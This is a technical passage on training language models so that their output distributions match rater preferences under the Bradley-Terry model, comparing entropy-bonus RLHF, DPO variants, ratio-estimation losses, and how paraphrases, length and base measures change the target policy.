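A developer who wants the Bradley-Terry policy itself, without the reference policy's habits mixed in, can adapt either of the usual methods. In RLHF, an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities replace their ratios to the reference policy's. Both changes are small, and both give exactly the right optimum on paper. Researchers who tried them on language models nevertheless put some of the reference policy back, mostly to keep the text readable, and this moves the optimum again. (The similarly named *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models that judge responses and is a different thing.)

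### Deriving the entropy bonus

Only the Bradley-Terry policy maximises the sum of expected reward and entropy, as proved earlier. Xiao and colleagues show that essentially no other bonus of this kind works. They add to each reward a bonus $R$ that depends only on the response's probability, so that the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y) + R(\pi(y))\bigr]$$

and they look for every $R$ that makes the Bradley-Terry policy the optimum, whatever the rewards are. At an optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. The derivative of the objective must therefore be the same for every response:

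$$r(y) + R(\pi(y)) + \pi(y)\,R'(\pi(y)) = \text{constant}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry policy, $r(y) = \log \pi(y) + \log Z$. Substituting this and moving $\log Z$ into the constant gives

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + c$$

Since the rewards can be anything, $\pi$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and Xiao and colleagues treat it as a variable. Differentiating removes $c$ and leaves what they call the preference matching differential equation:

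$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating $-1/\pi$ twice and dividing by $\pi$ gives every solution:

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect training. $C_1$ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. The last term contributes $\pi \cdot C_2/\pi = C_2$ for each response, so its total depends only on the number of responses. The remaining term, $-\log \pi$, averages to the entropy. The earlier KL divergence proof shows that this entropy bonus is also sufficient.

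For responses A, B and C with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the derivative at the Bradley-Terry policy is 1.30 for all three. At the sharper policy of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, it is 1.04 for A, 1.73 for B and 2.83 for C, so giving C more often raises the objective.

The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1, because any other weight leads to a different member of the power family. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy to rewards, but they tune its weight for performance. Xiao and colleagues let the bonus depend on the response itself as well as on its probability, which allows $C_2$ to differ between responses but changes nothing else. The usual KL penalty contains the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which does not fit this form, so standard RLHF cannot match preferences in general.

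Another extension in the paper is mistaken. It covers preference models in which a response's strength is an increasing function $g(r)$ of its reward other than $e^r$. The derivation assumes that dividing every strength by $Z$ shifts every reward by the same constant, which is true only when $g$ is exponential. With $g(r) = r$, the paper's formula gives a bonus of $-\pi/2$. For rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the resulting objective is highest when the model always gives A, although the matching policy has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Developers don't need the extension, because they can use $\log g(r)$ as the reward and add ordinary entropy.

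### Training with the bonus

Xiao and colleagues tested the plain entropy bonus on two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, with a public dataset of 112,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the perplexity of the trained models. A perplexity of 7 means that a model is about as uncertain about each token it writes as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 with standard RLHF and 2,343 with the entropy bonus. The increase for Llama-2-7B was much smaller, from 5.48 to 7.15, but the model sometimes repeated whole sentences, and one of its answers was the word "thank" over and over.

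The likely cause is the target itself. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and nearly all sequences of them are meaningless. A reward model is trained on few such sequences and assigns each of them some positive strength, so their total strength can exceed that of all the sensible answers. If so, OPT-1.3B was moving towards the optimum of its objective, and better optimisation would have made its text worse.

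Their remedy, conditional preference matching, divides the responses into a meaningful set and a meaningless one and demands matching only within the first. The reference policy decides which is which. If it gives a response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the response counts as meaningful and gets the entropy bonus. Otherwise it gets the usual KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. The optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \begin{cases} s_y & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \ge \alpha \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,s_y & \text{if } \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) < \alpha \end{cases}$$

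Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives standard RLHF, and lowering it towards 0 gives the plain entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues prove that the optimum matches preferences among the meaningful responses for any threshold. They do not claim this for pairs with one response on each side of the threshold, where the error can be worse than in standard RLHF. For example, the reference policy from the previous section gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the optimum is the Bradley-Terry policy, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, only C counts as meaningful, and the optimum is 0.43, 0.21 and 0.36. Standard RLHF gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so it produces C, the raters' least favourite response, less often.

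The threshold raises a second difficulty. Xiao and colleagues define it for whole responses and test values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. But a response of 108 tokens with a typical probability of 1/5 each has a probability of about $10^{-75}$, so no long response could pass. Since the three thresholds gave different results, the training code probably applied them to single tokens, as it does with the KL penalty. In that case the optimum is

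$$\pi(y) \propto s_y \prod_{i:\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) < \alpha} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

where the product runs over the tokens that the reference policy considers unlikely. Take two equally good replies, one of which contains a single surprising word with a reference probability of 1%. If the replies are otherwise made of likely tokens, the one with the surprising word is 100 times rarer at the optimum. Matching then holds only between replies whose unlikely tokens have the same combined probability.

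Xiao and colleagues judged the method by the mismatch measure from the previous section, the average KL divergence from the trained model's shares of two responses to the reward model's. They call it the preference matching divergence. These are the settings from which they take their headline results:

| Model and objective | Preference matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
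|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, $\beta = 1$, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| OPT-1.3B, $\beta = 0.1$, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 0.71 | 256 | 7.33 | 1.64 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.80 | 257 | 7.82 | 1.51 |

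The divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, and perplexity stayed close to that of standard RLHF at the better thresholds. The conditional variant also had a lower divergence at every other setting tested. However, even the best result, a divergence of 0.68, is far from a match. A model that always chose the same one of two equally good responses would score about the same.

The two headline figures also use different targets. Because the rewards are divided by $\beta$, the OPT-1.3B result at $\beta = 0.1$ measures closeness to strengths raised to the tenth power. Xiao and colleagues suggest that dividing by $\beta$ may correct a badly scaled reward model, but they do not check the scale against raters' choices. At $\beta = 1$, the lowest divergence for OPT-1.3B was 0.89, about a quarter below the 1.17 for standard RLHF.

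Length also complicates the comparison. The new method roughly doubled the length of responses, and at low thresholds they averaged almost exactly 256 tokens, which looks like a generation limit. A model assigns very different probabilities to responses of different lengths, so a model whose responses are all the same length could have a lower divergence without reflecting the reward model any better. Entropy also fell, which is odd because the method rewards it. The entropy figures are so small that they are probably per-token averages. If so, the total entropy of a response still rose, because the responses were so much longer.

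These 2024 results are for small models, and the paper reports no human judgments of the trained models' answers. Xiao and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more. They called their test for meaningful text "somewhat arbitrary" and left a counterpart of DPO for future work.

### Training on the comparisons directly

Such a counterpart only requires deleting the reference policy from DPO's loss. The policy's own log-probability then serves as the reward, and a comparison that $w$ won against $l$ adds

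$$-\log \frac{\pi(w)^\gamma}{\pi(w)^\gamma + \pi(l)^\gamma}$$

to the loss. With $\gamma = 1$, the fraction is the model's own share of $w$ in the pair, so the loss is lowest at the Bradley-Terry policy. For other values of $\gamma$, the optimum is proportional to $s_y^{1/\gamma}$, the member of the power family with $t = 1/\gamma$.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) uses $\gamma$ to control how spread out the trained policy is. At $\gamma = 2$, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and it approaches the greedy policy as $\gamma$ approaches 0. $\gamma$ is independent of the KL penalty, whereas DPO and RLHF become greedy when the penalty goes to zero. The paper proves that, for positive $\gamma$, the loss has a single minimum and no other point where training could stall. The proof requires Bradley-Terry preferences, comparisons of every pair, and a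 model that stores a separate adjustable probability for each response, which no language model does.

The method can also give some pairs more weight than others without changing the optimum, as long as a pair's weight does not depend on which response won. At the optimum, the updates from one response's wins cancel the updates from the other's, and they still cancel when both are multiplied by the same weight. *Soft Preference Optimization* gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. It also extends the loss to data in which a judge picks the best of several responses or ranks them all. The optimum is the same if those choices follow Luce's axiom with the same strengths.

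Contrastive preference optimization, another method from 2024, uses the same loss for comparisons with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ removed. Its developers presented it as an approximation to DPO that needs less compute. But removing the reference policy changes the target, so the loss approximates DPO only if the reference policy is close to uniform.

*Beyond RLHF* interprets $\gamma$ differently. It assumes that raters choose between two responses in proportion to $\pi^*(y)^\gamma$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy that training should recover. Sanborn and Griffiths made the same assumption about people judging fish, with a person's beliefs in place of the ideal policy. Under this assumption, $\pi^*$ is the Bradley-Terry policy only at $\gamma = 1$. *Beyond RLHF* usually sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes $\pi^*$ sharper than the raters' choices.

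Comparisons alone cannot determine the right $\gamma$. If raters prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, this is consistent with a target that makes A twice as likely as B at $\gamma = 1$, or four times as likely at $\gamma = 0.5$. The developer's choice of $\gamma$ therefore sets how strongly the model should favour the responses that raters prefer.

The framework leads to three training objectives. The first, preference maximum likelihood, is the loss above. The second, preference distillation, fits a reward model and then trains the policy to predict the reward model's probabilities instead of the recorded winners. If A beat B in the data, the first objective uses a target probability of 1 for A winning, while the second uses the reward model's prediction, such as 2/3, so a single chance result matters less. Developers can also use preference distillation on pairs that no human has compared.

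The third objective, reverse KL, minimises the KL divergence from the trained policy to the policy that the reward model defines. With a fitted reward $\hat r$, this is the same as maximising

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) + \gamma H(\pi)$$

At $\gamma = 1$, this is the objective that Xiao and colleagues derived from their differential equation. The likelihood and entropy methods therefore have the same optimum, but differ in whether the policy learns from fixed pairs of responses or from its own samples.

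### How fast training approaches the target

*Beyond RLHF* proves that all three methods approach the target at a rate of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For preference maximum likelihood, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; K\,\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

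Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

The theorem requires that the comparisons are independent and follow the assumed formula, that training can reach the target policy, and that the rewards are bounded. The responses shown to raters must also cover those the target would give. $C$ measures this coverage as the largest factor by which a policy's average squared error in reward can grow when the responses come from the target instead of the model that supplied the comparisons. If that model rarely produces the responses the target would give, $C$ is large and the bound is weak.

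The proof first uses maximum likelihood to bound the average squared error in the predicted preference probabilities by $4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Because the rewards are bounded, no probability is too close to 0 or 1, so small errors in probability imply small errors in reward differences. Coverage then extends this result from the sampled responses to responses drawn from the target distribution. Finally, the squared errors in log-probability bound the KL divergence. An earlier analysis by Agarwal and colleagues would have given a rate of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ in this setting, which requires four times as many comparisons to halve the error.

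If rewards can lie up to 10 above or below their average, the second step multiplies the bound by $e^{40}$, about $10^{17}$. Under this framework, a reward is $\gamma$ times the log-probability of a whole response, which can easily vary by more than that. The theorem shows that optimizing the objectives leads toward the right target as data accumulate, but it gives little indication of how many comparisons a language model needs.

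For reverse KL, the coverage number multiplies only the term for learning the reward model, not the one for learning the policy. This makes the bound smaller if there are fewer candidate reward models than policies, which the paper assumes because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The paper presents this result as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF tends to outperform DPO. That claim is too strong, because a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error, and the theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which is a large part of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. The two objectives also don't exactly match RLHF and DPO.

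Tuning $\beta$ cannot make RLHF converge to this target, because a fixed $\beta$ keeps the reference policy in the optimum and a shrinking one makes the optimum greedy. For A, B and C, with the same reference policy as before, RLHF comes closest to the Bradley-Terry policy at a $\beta$ of about 0.66, where its optimum is 0.65, 0.23 and 0.13 and the KL divergence from the Bradley-Terry policy to that optimum is 0.016. *Beyond RLHF* shows the same effect on a toy problem with random target and reference policies over ten tokens in each of ten contexts. Even with the best $\beta$ for each number of comparisons, RLHF's error levelled off above zero, while reverse KL's error kept falling.

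### The reference policy comes back

The guarantees cover the three objectives without a KL penalty, but the practical versions add one, as does the full loss of *Soft Preference Optimization*. Both papers compute the penalty on the model's own samples. They argue that DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset and can let it drift on others. The penalty limits this drift, but it also moves the optimum away from the Bradley-Terry policy.

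For reverse KL, the new optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; s_y^{1/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The reference policy has less influence than in RLHF because its exponent is below 1. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.5, the optimum in the example is 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, between RLHF's optimum at $\beta = 1$ and the Bradley-Terry policy. Changing the balance between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ moves the optimum smoothly from RLHF's towards the matching policy.

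The likelihood loss has no such formula, because its optimum depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare the three pairs equally often, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 with $\gamma = 1$, the optimum is about 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13. More data would not change this optimum, because the loss is an average over comparisons and the penalty's weight stays fixed. A developer who wants the exact target has to reduce that weight as the data grow. Unlike in RLHF, the policy does not become greedy when the penalty disappears.

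*Beyond RLHF* compares each new objective with the most similar existing method. For the first test, it trained two sizes of the language model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each trained model against human-written ones. In the table, preference distillation is compared with REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward by least squares.

| Objective | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
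|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| REBEL | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Each new objective did better than its counterpart, usually by one to three percentage points, with standard deviations of about one point over three training runs. The experiments also tested the entropy bonus again, this time on larger Pythia models, where it did no visible harm when combined with a KL penalty. Preference maximum likelihood stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did. For the smaller model, its KL divergence was 31, compared with 64 for DPO.

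In a second test, on general conversation with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preference maximum likelihood won 53.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO won 44.7%. The gap was only 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, and the two were level on MT-Bench. Preference distillation beat REBEL by about two points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

*Soft Preference Optimization* reports similar gains. Its developers trained Llama-2-7B on comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and measured win rates against the model before preference training. Their method's win rate was 61.6% with weighted comparisons and 60.8% without weighting, compared with 59.2% for DPO. Each figure is the best over several rounds of training, which inflates all three. When they computed the penalty on the dataset's responses instead of the model's own, the unweighted version's win rate was between 54.1% and 59.9%, depending on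 the formula. Which responses they used for the penalty therefore affected the win rate as much as the choice of loss did.

All these figures are win rates, which the greedy policy maximises. They show that objectives aimed at a distribution can compete on the usual benchmarks, and that dropping the reference policy from the loss need not ruin a model's text. They give no evidence that the trained models reproduce raters' frequencies. Testing that would have required comparing the models' probabilities with those frequencies, as Xiao and colleagues did with their reward model's predictions. Only *Beyond RLHF* measures the distance to a known target, and it does so on a toy problem.

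### Learning ratios of probabilities

Since the odds for every pair determine the whole policy, a developer can also treat training as the task of estimating ratios. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, use this to build a family of losses that includes DPO's. For a comparison between $w$ and $l$, they define a ratio from the data and a ratio from the model:

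$$q = \frac{P(l \succ w)}{P(w \succ l)}, \qquad u = \left[\frac{\pi(l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi(w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]^\beta$$

Training should make $u$ equal $q$ for every pair. To measure the error, they choose a strictly convex function $h$ and use the Bregman divergence, which is the gap at $q$ between the curve $h$ and its tangent at $u$:

$$h(q) - h(u) - h'(u)(q - u)$$

The gap is zero only when $u = q$. A dataset contains single results, not frequencies, so $q$ is unknown. But a comparison that $w$ wins occurs with probability $P(w \succ l)$, and multiplying this by $q$ gives $P(l \succ w)$, the probability of the opposite result. The term $h'(u)\,q$ therefore has the same average as $h'(1/u)$ over the recorded comparisons, because exchanging winner and loser turns $u$ into $1/u$. Apart from a constant, the loss for each comparison is

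$$h'(u)\,u - h(u) - h'(1/u)$$

and it no longer contains $q$. One choice of $h$ gives DPO. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every choice has the same optimum, which is DPO's and not the Bradley-Terry policy. Removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from $u$ and setting $\beta$ to 1 would make the Bradley-Terry policy the optimum for the whole family.

The choice of $h$ affects how strongly each comparison changes the model, and therefore which policy training reaches in practice. On a dialogue task with Pythia-2.8B, the version Kim and colleagues favor won 57.0% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, while DPO won 48.5%. Its outputs were also more varied, with an entropy of 3.01, compared with 2.80 for DPO and 3.51 for the model before preference training. Since the two losses share an optimum, these differences come from how training approaches it. Methods that change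 the optimum or approximate the loss mostly did better on either win rate or entropy and worse on the other.

Their preferred loss has a parameter, $\lambda$, that gives more weight to comparisons the model already predicts confidently. When $\lambda$ is positive, the loss from a single comparison falls without limit as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, whereas DPO's loss cannot fall below zero. The preferred loss therefore does not prevent the drift towards extreme odds that occurs with DPO when each pair appears only once in the data.

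A different kind of ratio works without comparisons altogether. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, train on single responses that someone has labelled good or bad. They write $p^+$ for the distribution of good responses and $p^-$ for that of bad ones, and assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two, with a share $c$ of good responses:

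$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = c\,p^+(y) + (1-c)\,p^-(y)$$

The policy learns the ratio $p^+(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, in effect by learning to tell good responses from the reference policy's responses in general. This ratio is at most $1/c$. Higuchi and Suzuki's earlier method, direct density ratio optimization, instead learns $p^-(y)/p^+(y)$, which is infinite for a bad response that never occurs among the good ones. This helps to explain why the method's training was unstable.

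The target is $p^+$, which again includes the reference policy. If a judge labels responses good with probabilities proportional to their strengths, $p^+$ is the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$, by the filtering argument of Pandey and colleagues. Even a uniform reference policy doesn't guarantee the Bradley-Terry policy, because the target also depends on how responses are labeled. In one dataset from the experiments, the winner of each pair of responses is labeled good and the loser bad. A model trained to copy the winners would reproduce each response's share of wins. For A, B and C, these shares are more even than the Bradley-Terry policy's probabilities if raters compare every pair equally often.

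The method does not need raters to follow the Bradley-Terry formula or any other model of preference. Takahashi and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the trained policy approaches $p^+$ if the model can represent it. Their error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, with much smaller constants than the earlier method's bound. But the error is the average squared difference between the two policies' probabilities, which is a weak measure for long texts. If neither policy gives any response a probability above $10^{-10}$, the squared error is at most $10^{-20}$, even if the two never produce the same response.

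The experiments covered four language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets. On the dataset with a single labelled response per prompt, the new method gave the largest model a length-adjusted win rate of 17.3% on AlpacaEval, against 15.7% for direct density ratio optimization and 9.3% for another method that uses single labels. On the dataset built from pairs, the new method and direct density ratio optimization both reached about 17%, and DPO, which saw the responses in pairs, reached 16.0%. DPO was clearly better for the two smallest models, so the benefit of training on pairs seems to depend on the model.

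## How length, paraphrases and the choice of response set change the target

The same answer can usually be worded in many ways, and each wording is a separate response. Suppose answer A has two wordings that raters like equally well. Each has a strength of 6, so the strengths now add up to 16 instead of 10, and the Bradley-Terry policy produces each wording 37.5% of the time. Although no rater's preferences have changed, answer A rises from 60% of samples to 75%, while B falls from 30% to 19% and C from 10% to 6%.

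The policy still has the right odds for every pair of texts. Each wording of A is twice as likely as B, so the two wordings together are four times as likely as B. Weak answers can gain probability in the same way. If C had twenty wordings and A and B had one each, the policy would produce C 69% of the time, although six out of seven raters prefer A to C.

"Proportional to strength" is therefore incomplete until someone decides which responses count and how much each one counts. With a weight $w(y)$ for each response, the full definition is

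$$\pi(y) = \frac{w(y)\,s_y}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,s_{y'}}$$

The Bradley-Terry policy as defined so far gives every possible text a weight of 1. Comparisons determine the strengths but carry no information about the weights.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the effect can become. In its example, 60% of people prefer one idea to another. The preferred idea has 10 wordings and the other has $n$. Training a policy on comparisons, with the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards, makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The preferred idea then appears with probability $15/(15+n)$, which is 60% when $n = 10$, 13% when $n = 100$ and 1.5% when $n = 1{,}000$.

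### Red buses and blue buses

Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's choice axiom in 1960. In the version retold in *Debreu’s choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2023), a commuter can go by car or by blue bus, and the bus company adds an otherwise identical red bus. The commuter should be as likely to drive as before, and the two buses should share the remaining trips. Luce's axiom rules this out because it keeps the odds of choosing the car over the blue bus fixed. In Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, the car and the bus take equally long, so each gets half the trips, but listing the buses by colour reduces the car's share to a third.

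The commuter is evenly split between any two of the three vehicles, so equal strengths fit the pairwise choices perfectly, and the problem appears only when those strengths are extended to the full set. The random-utility account of that extension adds independent noise to each option, but a commuter who is in the mood for a bus today likes both the red and the blue bus more.

When raters choose from longer lists, near-duplicates also distort the fitted strengths. Suppose a list contains two wordings of an idea that 60% of people prefer and one wording of its rival. People who prefer the popular idea split evenly between its wordings, so the three texts get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model that assumes Luce's axiom gives the rival the highest reward, and a greedy policy always chooses it. A policy that samples from these three texts in proportion to strength gives the popular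 idea 60% of the time, but only because its list has the same number of duplicates as the raters' list.

Xu and colleagues produced this reversal with real reward models, using a single prompt about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the raters and chose responses written by GPT-4 over those by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test comparisons. When each training list had one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, so the one GPT-3.5 response, with 30%, looked the strongest. Training on pairs avoids this error in the rewards, which is one reason to prefer pairs to longer lists, but it doesn't determine the weights.

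### Grouping, nesting and weighting

The most direct remedy is to assign strengths to meanings instead of texts. If answer A has a strength of 6 no matter how many wordings it has, it keeps its 60%, and the developer can divide that share among the wordings in any way.

Economists and transport researchers use a nested choice model instead, and another of Bierlaire's lectures, *Nested logit*, presents it as a way to relax the independence assumption. The model sorts options into nests of similar ones, and the strength of a nest $m$ is

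$$S_m = \Bigl(\sum_{y \in m} s_y^{1/\lambda}\Bigr)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The model picks a nest in proportion to $S_m$ and then an option within it in proportion to $s_y^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is Luce's rule, and the two wordings of A have a combined strength of 12. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, their combined strength approaches 6, as if the second wording were not there.

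A third remedy sets the weights $w(y)$ from a reference policy, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers with probability 1/3 and splits A's probability equally between its wordings. Multiplying these probabilities by the strengths gives 1 for each wording of A, 1 for B and 1/3 for C, so A again gets 60%.

| Method | A's share with one wording | A's share with two wordings | One wording's share against B |
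|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Grouping by meaning, even split | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Nested model, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| Reference weights | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Raters prefer either wording of A to B 67% of the time, and only equal weights reproduce that figure in the last column. No method can keep A at 60% and also match raters on every pair of texts, because two wordings that are each twice as likely as B are together four times as likely as B. When raters are choosing between answers, giving up the match between texts seems the smaller loss, because their 2-to-1 preference is for answer A over answer B, and the policy still gives A twice as often as B.

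Grouping requires a test for sameness of meaning. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, and uses a language model to judge this. The test separates a bare answer from the same answer with one extra fact, because the longer text entails the shorter one but not the reverse. Elaborations of an answer can therefore multiply as paraphrases did before grouping. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the work by comparing each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. The procedure still takes a few dozen short model runs per prompt, and it assumes that equivalence is transitive, so that two answers matching the representative also match each other. A chain of small changes in wording can break that assumption.

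Even measuring how often a policy expresses a given meaning takes many samples. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) argues for assigning probabilities to concepts rather than strings, where a concept's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Since nobody can list all those strings, the paper's method runs the system repeatedly and counts how many outputs express each concept.

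The wordings of an answer may also differ in strength. If one wording of A has a strength of 6 and a ruder one has 2, A's strength could be the average, 4, or the maximum, 6, which gives A a share of 50% or 60%. In a nested model, A's strength ranges from close to the maximum, 6, when $\lambda$ is near 0 to the sum, 8, when $\lambda$ is 1. Pairwise comparisons can help estimate $\lambda$ if the wordings differ in strength, because $\lambda$ affects how often the stronger one wins within the nest. If the wordings are equally strong, as in the table, the predicted pairwise choices are the same for every value of $\lambda$.

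Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, instead of sorting responses into groups. They weight each response by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response, so near-duplicates split one region between them. In one example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the last response gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and only slightly reduces the other weights.

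Procaccia and colleagues use these weights to fit rewards. When raters have diverse tastes and no set of strengths fits their preferences exactly, adding near-duplicates can change all the fitted rewards, and the weights prevent this. In a test with generated descriptions of Paris, an ordinary reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, descriptions about art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers built the data to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

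Stable rewards are not enough to keep the policy stable. If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, two wordings of A with the right reward still get 75% between them when the policy counts each text once, so the weights must enter the policy too. With the three responses at the corners and weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the weighted policy gives A 62% of the time before the near-duplicate is added and 67% after. The remaining change would shrink if the two texts were closer together. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the guarantee depends on how the developer represents responses, measures the distance between them and sets the boundary of the space.

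### Length

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so long answers usually have far more wordings than short ones. Xu and colleagues consider an idea that takes about ten words to express and a rival that takes about a thousand. Even if 60% of people prefer the short one, a policy that matches raters on every pair of texts would almost always express the long one. This may help explain why responses grew to what looks like the length limit when Xiao and colleagues relied more heavily on the entropy bonus.

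Dumoulin and colleagues found the same problem by starting instead with a language model's distribution over sentences and asking which sentences a rater would prefer if their probabilities were the Bradley-Terry strengths. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 1/5, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about $10^{-14}$ and a 30-token sentence about $10^{-21}$. The rater would then prefer the shorter sentence with odds of about ten million to one.

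To test this, they trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used the probability it gave each sentence as that sentence's strength for a synthetic annotator. The annotator compared sentences written by a second model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens. It preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens to those of 30 or more in 97% of comparisons, although the first model rarely writes a short sentence. A short sentence usually has a higher probability than a long one, but there are so many long sentences that together they take nearly all the probability.

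Dumoulin and colleagues propose a length-normalised rule instead:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{p^*(a)^{1/|a|}}{p^*(a)^{1/|a|} + p^*(b)^{1/|b|}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$, so $p^*(a)^{1/|a|}$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With this rule, the annotator trained on long sentences preferred short ones in only 5% of comparisons. An annotator trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens preferred short ones almost every time under both rules.

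The rule assumes that raters respond to a text's average log-probability per token and that length itself doesn't matter. A 20-token sentence and a 30-token sentence are then equally good if every token in both has a probability of 1/5. Dumoulin and colleagues find this more realistic than a strong preference for brevity, and note that human raters slightly favour longer responses. But their annotators were language models, so the experiment does not test whether people follow the rule.

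Dumoulin and colleagues prove that training can recover $p^*$ exactly if the annotator and the trained model both follow the length-normalised rule. However, this target can be far sharper than the raters' choices. For responses of length $L$, the strength $s_y$ is $p^*(y)^{1/L}$, so $p^*(y)$ is proportional to $s_y^L$. If A, B and C have two tokens each, their probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With 50 tokens each, A is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely as B, even though a third of raters prefer B to A. Unless raters are almost evenly split between most long texts, the rule leads to a nearly greedy policy.

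### Images and other continuous outputs

An image generator whose pixels can take any value in a range produces each exact image with probability zero. Its policy is a density, which means probability per unit of some quantity, and the choice of quantity affects the result. Suppose a generator picks one grey level $x$ between 0 and 1, and raters like all greys equally. If the density is uniform in $x$, half of the samples are below 0.5. But a developer could describe the same greys by the light that a screen emits, which is roughly $u = x^2$. If the density is uniform in $u$, then

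$$P(x < 0.5) = P(u < 0.25) = 0.25$$

so only a quarter of the samples are that dark. Both policies are proportional to strength, and no comparison of greys can decide between them.

The missing ingredient is a base measure $\mu$, which assigns a size to every region of the space of outputs. It takes the place of the weights $w(y)$:

$$\pi(dy) = \frac{s(y)\,\mu(dy)}{\int s(y')\,\mu(dy')}$$

The usual base measure for texts counts each string once. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator of numbers from −10 to 10, and the base measure there was ordinary distance along the line. The wide peak's 60% share depends on that choice, because stretching the scale around the narrow peak would give that peak more weight without changing any pairwise preference.

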